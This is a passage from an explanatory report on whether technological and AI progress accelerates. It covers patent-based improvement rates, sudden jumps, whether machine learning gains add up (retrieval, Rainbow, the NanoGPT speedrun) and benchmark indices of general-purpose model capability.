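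Under their model, a change in the underlying rate is also hard to detect. Suppose a technology improves by 10% in an average year, with random variation of about 10 percentage points from year to year. A decade averaging 7% followed by a decade averaging 13% would then be unremarkable, even though progress would appear to have nearly doubled. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points. The apparent changes of pace in the histories of the recorder and the telephone could be partly chance.

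Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several formulas using the same kind of backward test. Wright's law, which ties falling costs to the total number of units ever produced, gave the best forecasts, and assuming a constant yearly rate worked almost as well. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether rates rise over time.

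The most direct test of whether technologies improve at a constant or a rising rate remains the 2011 study of information technology, in which Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth in all six series. Farmer and Lafond cite it as a reason to think a constant rate may be a good approximation only over about 50 years or less. Nobody appears to have run an equally direct test on Magee's 28 technologies. A constant rate is a good working assumption for a few decades, but the evidence for it is too weak to rule out moderate acceleration.

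### Why software appears to improve fastest

Most fields, including much of software, have no long record of measured performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast they improve. It sorts American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields, which together cover 97% of the patents in its data.

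Singh and colleagues then used citations to estimate how fast each field improves. A patent counts as central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect earlier patents to later ones. Among 30 technologies with measured rates, those with more central patents improved faster, so they fitted a formula to these 30 and applied it to every field. Raising a field's average centrality from 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies its estimated rate by about 3.5.

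Fields improve by an estimated 19% a year on average, but more than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5%. The slowest include candles, handles and coat hangers, at about 3%. The 20 fastest all involve software, led by network management at 229%. Only 201 fields improve faster than integrated circuits, and 106 of them are among the 174 fields in computing and communications.

The ranking is more believable than the estimated rates. All 20 software estimates are above 140%, more than twice the highest rate in Magee's list of measured technologies, so they extrapolate the formula far beyond the data behind it. If k were literally 229%, the technology would improve almost tenfold every year and about nine-billion-fold in a decade. Singh and colleagues note that their software estimates exceed the rates others have observed for many algorithms.

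Changes in how companies file patents can also distort such estimates. Barry and colleagues applied two earlier patent-based formulas to hybrid corn, whose yields rose by 1.2% to 2.4% a year in field tests and patent documents. The predictions agreed with the field tests only when the researchers excluded patents filed after patenting practices changed in 2008.

Singh and colleagues suggest that fields with central patents may improve faster because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. This fits the argument that shared building blocks help software progress. But the study assigns each field a single constant rate for the whole period, so it can show at most that software improves quickly, not that its progress accelerates.

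Among the largest fields listed, the one closest to narrow AI combines image analysis with digital watermarking. Its estimated improvement rate is 42%, slightly above that of integrated circuits. The patent data end in 2015, so the estimate covers little of the period when neural networks dominated image recognition.

The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates between fields. This agrees with Basnet and Magee's view that the nature of a technology determines how fast it improves. However, the size of a field is a poor guide to how quickly its research effort is growing.

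### Sudden jumps

Progress that averages 10% a year could come from thousands of small improvements or from a few big ones. To look for big ones, AI Impacts (2019) gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, chose measures for some of them, and expressed each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

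A study of 38 trends found 88 sudden jumps, in 20 of the trends, that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Many appeared in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events clearly caused a jump of a century or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

On average, these large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to have jumps, so the figure for ordinary technologies is probably lower. Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* covers a less selective list of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia article. Sempere judged that 12 had made a big jump, but guessed that only about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. Most progress therefore seems to come from smaller steps.

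Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A technology that improves by 0.1% a year needs only an 11% improvement to jump a century ahead, while one that improves by 40% a year needs a 29-fold improvement to jump even ten years. So a lack of jumps in computing or communications doesn't mean all the advances in those fields were small.

Some jumps also come from gradual progress that reaches a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the Atlantic flight of 1919 as an example. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to cross did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. The jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons, by contrast, came from a newly discovered source of energy. Explosives had become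 about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were thousands of times more powerful again.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed rate fairly sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. For example, the maximum intensity of artificial light grew by about 0.5% a year until 1943, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, largely because of lasers. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a technology may progress fairly steadily under one principle and then at a new rate under the next, much as Lienhard's distinction between improvement and replacement suggests.

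AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more ahead of the previous trend in its two cases from narrow AI. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and the point Grace singles out was only four years ahead of the trend. In image recognition, AlexNet, a neural network that won a major competition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead. The chess ratings are fairly strong evidence that playing strength improved steadily, though they end before Stockfish's jump in efficiency in 2020. The evidence from AlexNet is much weaker because the competition had only two years of earlier results.

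## Whether machine learning advances add up

Most machine learning papers report that a new method beats an older one. The case for acceleration depends on these gains combining, so that a system using several of the methods beats a system using any one of them.

### How researchers test whether gains combine

Researchers measure a new method against an existing system, called a baseline. To test whether the gains from published changes add up, they can add the changes to one strong baseline, one after another, and measure the result each time. They can also run an ablation study, which starts from a system with all the changes and removes one at a time.

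Suppose three changes each cut training time by 10% when used alone. If they don't interfere with one another, together they should leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the original time. Now suppose engineers combine them and 80% remains. Because gains of this kind multiply, the right comparison uses logarithms:

share of the expected gain = ln(0.80) / ln(0.729) = 0.71

The actual gain was about 71% of the expected gain. Perhaps two of the changes partly fix the same inefficiency, or one makes another less effective.

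How valuable a change looks can depend heavily on whether researchers test it by adding it or by removing it. If two changes each solve the same problem completely, either one looks valuable when researchers add it alone but worthless when they remove it alone, because the other still solves the problem.

The choice of baseline matters even more. A weak system has many faults, so almost any sensible change improves it, but in a strong system, another method may already have fixed the fault that the change addresses.

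### Text retrieval from 1998 to 2008

Text retrieval, the task of ranking documents by how well they match a query, is a narrow field that has long used shared tests. The main ones come from TREC, an annual evaluation in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered a decade of published results on TREC collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. Most of the baselines were weak, often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from that evaluation.

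If the best known system scores 0.30 and a paper raises a baseline from 0.20 to 0.24, the paper can report a 20% improvement. Ten papers could do the same with ten different methods without any of them scoring above 0.30.

The title overstates the case somewhat. Armstrong and colleagues also switched common techniques on and off in a single search engine. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) report in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the gains from this experiment did add up on average, although each technique's benefit depended on which others were on.

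Kharazmi and colleagues also think that many readers misread the 2009 graphs. The most prominent line on each graph showed the best TREC score, which usually came from systems that received a long description of what the user wanted, but many of the published experiments used only a short title as the query. On every collection they re-plotted, at least two published results beat the best TREC score for short queries, and on two collections most did. So retrieval had made some progress, though much less than the number of successful papers implied.

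Their own experiments support the complaint about baselines. They applied six methods for making search results more varied to 71 systems from TREC's web search evaluations. A significant gain on a weak system did not reliably predict a gain on a strong one, and some strong systems got worse. Testing on several weak systems didn't solve the problem. At best, it made researchers more confident that a method would not seriously harm a strong system.

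Lin (2018), a retrieval researcher, made a similar complaint about neural networks, citing recent papers whose results were no better than those of a well-tuned older method. He publicly recanted a year later, after ranking methods built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, had produced clear gains. Retrieval did advance, but largely by adopting a general method from outside the field. This fits the pattern Sutton describes, and it did not require the field's own small improvements to add up.

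### Later retests in machine learning

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found much the same in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. Papers had reported large gains over more than a decade, but some had compared a new method on a stronger network with an old method on a weaker one, and some had tuned their settings on the test images. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuning procedure, the newer methods were only marginally better than methods from 2006 and 2009.

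In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a single codebase. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly either minor or developed in that same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that many gains depend on details of the original code. If so, a method can improve performance in its inventors' code but help little in other people's.

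More recent work on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's connections during training, is less discouraging. Papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimizers, including AdamW, after carefully tuning each one. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.1-fold speed-up is 14% to 28% of the claimed gains. Much of the claimed advantage had come from comparing new optimizers with poorly tuned versions of AdamW, but a few, including Muon, still beat the tuned version.

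### Six improvements to one game-playing agent

The best-known success comes from video games. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games from the picture and the score. Other papers improved it in different ways. *Rainbow* (2017), by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, combined six of these improvements in a single program, which learned each of 57 games separately. Its median score was 223% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN and 164% for the best of the earlier variants listed in the paper.

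The ablation study showed that the improvements contributed very unequally. Removing either prioritised replay, which repeats the most informative experiences more often, or multi-step learning lowered the median score sharply. Removing double Q-learning, which corrects a tendency to overestimate the value of actions, made little difference.

The gains also overlapped. On its own, double Q-learning had raised DQN's median score from 79% to 117%, a factor of 1.48. The variant that scored 164% had raised it by a factor of 2.08. Those two factors multiply to 3.1, but all six improvements together raised the score by a factor of only 2.8. This is a rough check, because gains in game scores don't have to multiply the way gains in training time do. Still, combining the improvements produced a much better program than any of the separate papers had. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) later raised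 scores further in *Beyond The Rainbow* by adding six more improvements.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Rainbow combined methods once, while contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have done so more than 80 times. In this open contest, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, they try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Language models count as general-purpose AI, but the contest has a single task and a single measure of progress.

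Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the rules and the early records. The model must reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, and contestants may not change the training or test data. Because training involves chance, they must submit enough runs to show that the average run reaches the target, with less than a 1% probability that the result is due to luck. The current record's code is public, and a new record usually modifies it.

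Differences between machines could easily be larger than small gains, so contestants rerun the old record's code alongside their own. In an example from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same code. With the contestant's changes, it took 86.22 seconds. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time, for a new record of 85.58 seconds.

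The table shows how the record has fallen. The rates are calculated from the dates and times.

| Date | Record number | Training time | Average cut per record since the row above | Average cut per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 1 | 45 min | – | – |
| 19 November 2024 | 12 | 5.03 min | 18% | 32% |
| 26 January 2025 | 21 | 2.93 min | 5.8% | 21% |
| March 2026 | 77 | 1.43 min | 1.3% | 5% |
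| June 2026 | latest claim | 1.29 min | – | 3–4% |

Stricter timing rules raised the time of the 21st record to 3.00 minutes in February 2025, and the next row uses that figure as its starting point. Wang (2026) reported the June 2026 time of 77.34 seconds, which is a claim by the company Recursive. The previous record was 79.7 seconds.

The monthly pace varied a lot between the 21st and 77th records. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months, or roughly 7% a month. The record then fell by about 9% a month until March 2026. Progress clearly accelerated over the year to March 2026, and Gundlach (2026) says in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* that it had recently sped up. The monthly pace has dropped again since March, and it is far below where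 it started.

The gain per record, by contrast, fell steeply in the first eight months, but METR finds no trend in the average percentage gain since January 2025. From the 19th record to the 82nd, set in April 2026, contestants cut training time by 57%, with no single step larger than 8%.

### Why the first gains came so fast

The early pace came mostly from a backlog of existing ideas. The first record used a fairly old design, and contestants could speed it up by copying what other researchers had learned since. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Ideas copied directly from papers or software made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and new ideas made it 1.6 times faster. Together these factors account for the 31-fold speed-up.

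The 12th record is a good example of the early gains that took little effort. A contestant switched to a newly released software tool for computing attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another, and cut the time by 30%. The tool is sophisticated, but other people had already built it.

This makes the first rows of the table a poor guide to how fast new knowledge accumulates. Gundlach instead compares the speedrun with the original 2019 GPT-2. He estimates that the computation needed to train such a model, with the data and model size held fixed, has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is fast, but much slower than the rate in the contest's early months.

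Muon was the one new idea among the early records, but it also built on earlier work. Jordan worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun on image recognition, a narrow task, and its central calculation came from a theoretical paper by Bernstein and Newhouse. Muon cut the record by 21% in October 2024. Two weeks later, Jordan cut another 14% by dividing Muon's computations among the eight chips, an improvement that was only possible once Muon existed. Outside the contest, the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

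### Whether the gains really add up

Every speedrun record has to beat the best system so far. That rules out the weak-baseline problem, but it also makes the contest look more cumulative than machine learning as a whole, because changes that fail to combine with earlier ones never become records. Contestants told METR that they spend most of their time on such failures. One spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, only one of which worked.

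*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that 16 changes from the burst of progress in 2025 each saved between half a second and four seconds, for a total of 28 seconds. The record fell by about 35 seconds over the period. If the same savings had been counted for several changes, the total would have been higher than that. But the estimates are rough, and they measure what each change added to a system that already contained many of the others, so they don't show how much each would have saved on the original program.

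A better test is to apply the whole collection of changes to a different model or project. The speedrun has a second track with a model almost three times as large, where contestants got most of their improvement by transferring the small track's changes, essentially in one step. Gundlach finds that the total gains on the two tracks are very similar. Andrej Karpathy, whose program was the contest's starting point, also used many of the speedrun's changes in nanochat, a separate open project. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he can now train a model at least as good as the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, although cheaper computing accounts for part of the drop.

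These transfers are much more successful than those in Narang and colleagues' study. One reason may be that the changes came as a set tuned to work together, whereas Narang and colleagues took changes from many unrelated programs. Jordan still expects that some of the speedrun's methods won't work on much larger models.

### How much work each gain took

Unlike most histories of technology, the speedrun offers some evidence on research effort. METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which together took 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the interview figures, so METR scaled them up and got about 16 hours for each 1% since January 2025.

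Before then, each 1% had taken only a little over an hour. Most of the difference comes from switching from borrowed ideas to new ones. METR estimates that each 1% takes about eight times as much work with a new idea as with a borrowed one, not counting the original work behind the borrowed idea.

Since January 2025, the effort needed for a given percentage speedup appears to have stayed level while training became about twice as fast. This corresponds to a φ of about 1, meaning that fixed effort produces steady exponential growth in training speed. Both contestants said that improvements in their tools and intuition roughly offset the growing scarcity of good ideas.

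This is close to a direct observation of accumulated advances offsetting rising difficulty, but the measurements are too rough to give a precise value for φ. Even if φ were 0.5, doubling the speed would make each further 1% only 41% harder, and at 0.8, the value for chips, the change would be smaller. METR's correction factor alone could plausibly lie between 1.07 and 2.62, and the language model's estimates for individual records agreed poorly with what the contestants said. The figures also leave out work that led to no particular record. One contestant put his background thinking and discussion at about 500 hours, nearly a third of METR's estimate for all 82 records. METR doubts that the effort needed for each further 1% would stay level over a wider range.

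If each 1% really did take a stable number of hours, the ups and downs in the monthly pace mostly reflect how much time people spent on the contest. At 16 hours for each 1%, a 9% cut takes about 150 hours, roughly a month of full-time work for one person. A few enthusiasts joining or leaving could easily make progress seem to speed up or slow down. This is more likely because the top 10 of the 38 contestants account for 90% of the total speed-up.

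### Reproducing the records

Advances can accumulate only if other people can reproduce them. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents, programs that write and run code on their own, could reproduce advances. The benchmark has 19 tasks, each based on one step in the speedrun. An agent receives the code of one record and must match the speed of the next. In some versions it also gets a hint, which may be an outline of the new code, a description in words or a short text resembling a research paper.

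The agents struggled even with detailed hints, and the best recovered less than half of the speed-up that people had achieved. The written descriptions of the improvements evidently left out much of what the agents needed to make them work. This fits Narang and colleagues' suspicion that gains depend on details of the program, although a skilled engineer might have filled in what was missing more easily.

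These results describe models from the first half of 2025, and the test would be hard to repeat fairly today. When METR started newer agents from the 12th record, one wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named some that came after that record, which it had apparently learned in training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run more recent experiments on a separate speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer. It found that agents were very good at combining existing methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Its larger study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs with 18 models, and none produced a fundamentally new method. This evidence suggests that combining known advances has become much easier to automate than finding new ones.

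### Why some fields accumulate and others don't

Text retrieval had good shared tests throughout its decade of poor progress, and TREC's organisers recorded the best score every year. But authors and reviewers often ignored those scores, so researchers could choose their own baselines. The speedrun counts only results that beat the current record, so contestants can't choose what to compare against.

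Journals and conferences can enforce a weaker version of this rule. Lin notes that in computational linguistics, authors usually copy the table of earlier results from the last paper and add their own, so readers can see at once whether a new method beats the best earlier one. He thinks reviewers in that field would probably reject the selective comparisons that were common in retrieval.

Open code makes it practical to start from the best system. Kharazmi and colleagues report that retrieval researchers are increasingly concerned that commercial secrecy and private data keep them from using the best systems and force them to test on weaker ones. In the speedrun, anyone can download the record-holding code and change one line. Open code also helps people find mistakes. According to METR, one record came partly from the discovery that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months.

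A shared test can't create progress when researchers lack good ideas. Researchers who analyse recorded music run a yearly evaluation much like TREC, and it showed that scores on some tasks had stopped rising. Kharazmi and colleagues say this led people to move on to other problems. In speech recognition, by contrast, similar record-keeping showed steady improvement over many years.

Fixed tests also have drawbacks. In January 2025, a contestant trained the speedrun's model in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by changing how the program splits text into pieces. The result didn't count because the rules fix the text format. The rules also favour changes that help immediately, so the contest could miss advances like Arthur and Polak's adder, whose parts weren't worth keeping without an intermediate goal.

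## Whether machine learning performance has been improving faster

Contestants in the speedrun can keep halving the training time, so a steady rate of progress is easy to recognise. Most machine learning results, however, are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and the same scores can be interpreted as slowing, steady or accelerating progress.

### How the scale decides the answer

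Suppose an image classifier labels 90% of the test pictures correctly at first, 95% two years later and 97.5% two years after that. Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points and then by only 2.5, but errors halved each time, a steady cut of 29% a year. Now suppose that 2% of the pictures have wrong labels, so even a perfect classifier would appear to get 2% wrong. Errors above that 2% fell by 63% in the first two years and by 83% in the next two.

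| Measure | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | Slowing |
| Errors | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | Steady |
| Avoidable errors | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | Accelerating |

Error rates are usually more informative than accuracy because users lose money or time when a system makes mistakes. Subtracting the unavoidable errors is also reasonable, but when accuracy is near its ceiling, the result depends on a guess about how many there are. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the two error reductions are 56% and 63%, a much milder acceleration.

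A benchmark can't register much progress once scores are close to its maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Researchers then switch to a harder test, where scores start low again. They can compare 95% on the old test with 30% on the new one only if some systems have scores on both. Researchers also tend to build new tests from problems that current systems fail but later ones might solve, so rapid early gains on a new test are weak evidence of acceleration.

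Chess ratings have no formal maximum, but they measure strength relative to other players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so an engine rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, notes that such ratings have a real meaning as chances of winning, but only for beating others. Draws also create a practical ceiling on ratings. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a nearly perfect engine will rarely lose, however good its opponent is.

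### Five decades of inputs and outputs

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to avoid these problems by combining many benchmarks into one index. They took 8,858 task-dataset pairs from Papers With Code, a database of published results. One such pair might be translation into German and a particular collection of English texts. Only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more entries.

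Whenever a new system beats the record on a pair, they calculate the percentage improvement. The index then grows each day by:

daily growth = average improvement × (records set that day ÷ pairs added in the past year)

The average gives more weight to pairs with more entries. If new results beat two records in a day by an average of 5%, and researchers have added 200 pairs in the past year, the index grows by 0.05% that day. After 250 such days, it would be about 13% higher. Because new pairs keep entering, the index can keep rising after old benchmarks reach their ceilings.

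The index therefore depends on both the number of records researchers set and the size of the improvements. Twice as many records of the same size would roughly double its growth, even if progress on each task stayed the same. The problem of scale also remains, since going from 90% to 95% accuracy counts as a 5.6% improvement if the database lists accuracy, but as a 50% improvement if it lists errors.

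Douglas and Verstyuk compared the index with the number of AI papers and patents per year, and with results in chess, image recognition and language modelling. All grew roughly exponentially over long periods. Papers and patents doubled every ten years, or about 7% a year. The index and the chess ratings doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, or 26% to 32% a year. If a doubling in chess means twice the odds of beating a fixed opponent, this growth equals 40 to 48 rating points a year.

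They explain the long-run trend with a production function:

output = A × (computing power)^0.20 × (researchers)^0.80

Computing power is the total capacity of computers in the United States, estimated from investment, prices and depreciation. The count of researchers includes everyone who works as a computer scientist or systems analyst. The exponents come from standard economic theory rather than from a fit to the AI data. The theory takes pay's share of the value that firms add as the exponent for labour, and in the American research industry this share is about 80%. The remaining 20% is the exponent for computing power. For the whole economy, the share left after pay is 45%.

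With the number of researchers fixed, doubling computing power raises output by only 15%. If computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every ten years, which matches the growth of papers and patents. The equation explains between 66% and 93% of the variation in the six measures, although almost any steadily growing curve would fit them fairly well because they mostly rise.

The equation has no separate term for accumulated advances. Douglas and Verstyuk treat productivity, A, as varying around a fixed average, so growing inputs can account for most of the long-run trend without earlier advances making researchers more productive. But they acknowledge that A may itself be growing exponentially, and their data can't easily distinguish this from faster growth in the inputs.

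The benchmark measures and patents have grown faster in recent years. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark index. Douglas and Verstyuk offer several explanations:

- The measures differ in kind. Image recognition scores have a ceiling, as on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, where modern systems already score perfectly. Chess ratings are relative, and the index keeps adding new tests.
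- More efficient algorithms may improve benchmark scores more than they help researchers publish papers or obtain patents.
- AI probably received a growing share of the world's computing power, while the equation assumes a constant share. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.
- A few decades of yearly data make a small sample, so part of the difference could be chance.

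The computing explanation fits the numbers well. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. Putting that rate into their equation gives a doubling of output every 2.5 years, close to the observed growth of the index. If this is right, the increase in computing power is enough to explain why performance accelerated, without a rise in productivity.

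### Chess, image recognition and protein structure

Looking at individual tasks avoids the problem of counting records across thousands of benchmarks. For chess, the table uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the leading program at the end of each year. For image recognition, it uses the best results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a system makes an error if the right label isn't among its five guesses. The protein scores come from the hardest category of CASP, a contest held every two years in which systems predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The chess and protein figures are rounded.

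| Task | Period | Change | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating | 1984–2007 | 1,630 to 2,935 | 57 points |
| Chess, rating | 2007–2018 | 2,935 to 3,490 | 50 points |
| Images, errors | 2010–2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 9% fewer |
| Images, errors | 2011–2015 | 25.8% to 3.6% | 39% fewer |
| Images, errors | 2015–2017 | 3.6% to 2.3% | 21% fewer |
| Images, errors | 2017–2021 | 2.3% to 1.2% | 15% fewer |
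| Proteins, points short of 100 | 2016–2018 | 60 to 41 | 17% fewer |
| Proteins, points short of 100 | 2018–2020 | 41 to 13 | 44% fewer |

Chess comes closest to steady progress. A gain of 50 to 57 points a year raises an engine's odds against a fixed opponent by 33% to 39%. But the comparison depends on where one divides the series, because the top rating jumped by about 300 points in 2008, when the association began testing on much faster computers. Dividing at the end of 2008 instead gives 67 points a year before and 25 after, which looks like a sharp slowdown.

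Brundage (2015) argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* that the best performance on an ordinary computer and the best on the largest available cluster are different measures, and that researchers should speak of several "states of the art" and state the conditions for each.

More recent chess figures come from Stockfish's developers, who announced gains of up to 50 points for version 16 in 2023, 46 for version 17 in 2024 and 20 for version 17.1 in March 2025. That is at most about 40 points a year since version 15 came out in April 2022. Matches between successive versions tend to show larger gains than matches against other opponents, so these figures don't suggest that chess engines have been improving faster than before.

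Progress in image recognition did speed up for a few years. Error rates on ImageNet fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet and then by an average of 39% a year until 2015, as researchers adopted neural networks and made them deeper. The pace then dropped by about half, and dropped again after 2017. Some of this slowdown may be because a number of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous, which limits how high measured accuracy can go. On the stricter test that allows only one guess, the best published accuracy rose from about 90% in 2021 to 91% in 2022. Researchers have largely moved on to other tests since then.

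The same results show how much the choice of scale matters in real data. Between 2010 and 2017, the error rate fell more than 12-fold, while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 97.7%, a relative increase of only 36%. Douglas and Verstyuk use the logarithm of accuracy for this series, so most of the later progress hardly shows up.

The most dramatic change was in protein structure prediction. Scores in the hardest category of the CASP contest had improved little in the decade before 2016. AlphaFold raised the top team's typical score to almost 60 out of 100 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. At that level, many predictions of single proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. The organisers then put more weight on harder problems, such as how several proteins fit together, so the old series can't show whether the pace has continued.

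All three fields kept building on earlier work, but none improved at a percentage rate that rose for decades. Chess engines improved fairly steadily. Image recognition and protein structure prediction sped up when neural networks proved effective, and then either slowed or came too close to the test's maximum score to improve much further.

### An index for general-purpose models

The best evidence of recent acceleration comes from general-purpose AI. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, as long as enough models were tested on overlapping sets.

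Epoch AI also built a mathematics index with this kind of method, using the following formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is essentially the chess formula, with a question in place of the opponent. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. A straight line on such a scale therefore means steady exponential growth in those odds, and a steeper line means acceleration.

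*General capability* compares the points to IQ points, whose size depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as one from 85 to 100. It also argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are meant to measure, and gives the apparent acceleration of 2024 as an example.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). The change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

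Epoch AI didn't compare this sudden change with a curve that steepens gradually. Its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, warns that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

A broader analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve, including gradual ones, to the early part of four series and checked how well each predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. But several other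 accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear how the pace changed.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

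Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that record scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The pace has been steady since then. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

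If each advance kept making the next one come sooner, the second of these rates should have been higher than the first. A single increase in the rate, followed by steady progress, looks more like the effect of a new method, as when AlexNet changed the pace of progress in image recognition. But two years is a short time, and individual scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so a rise from 14 to 17 points a year could easily go unnoticed.

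### Faster progress at one company

Results may differ for unreleased models. METR worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026 and saw results for models that weren't yet public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is less certain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

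The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

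The measured speedup in Anthropic's public models, as scored by Epoch AI, depends heavily on a single release. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the calculation ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rise is 16 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic made one large step and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

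### METR's time horizons

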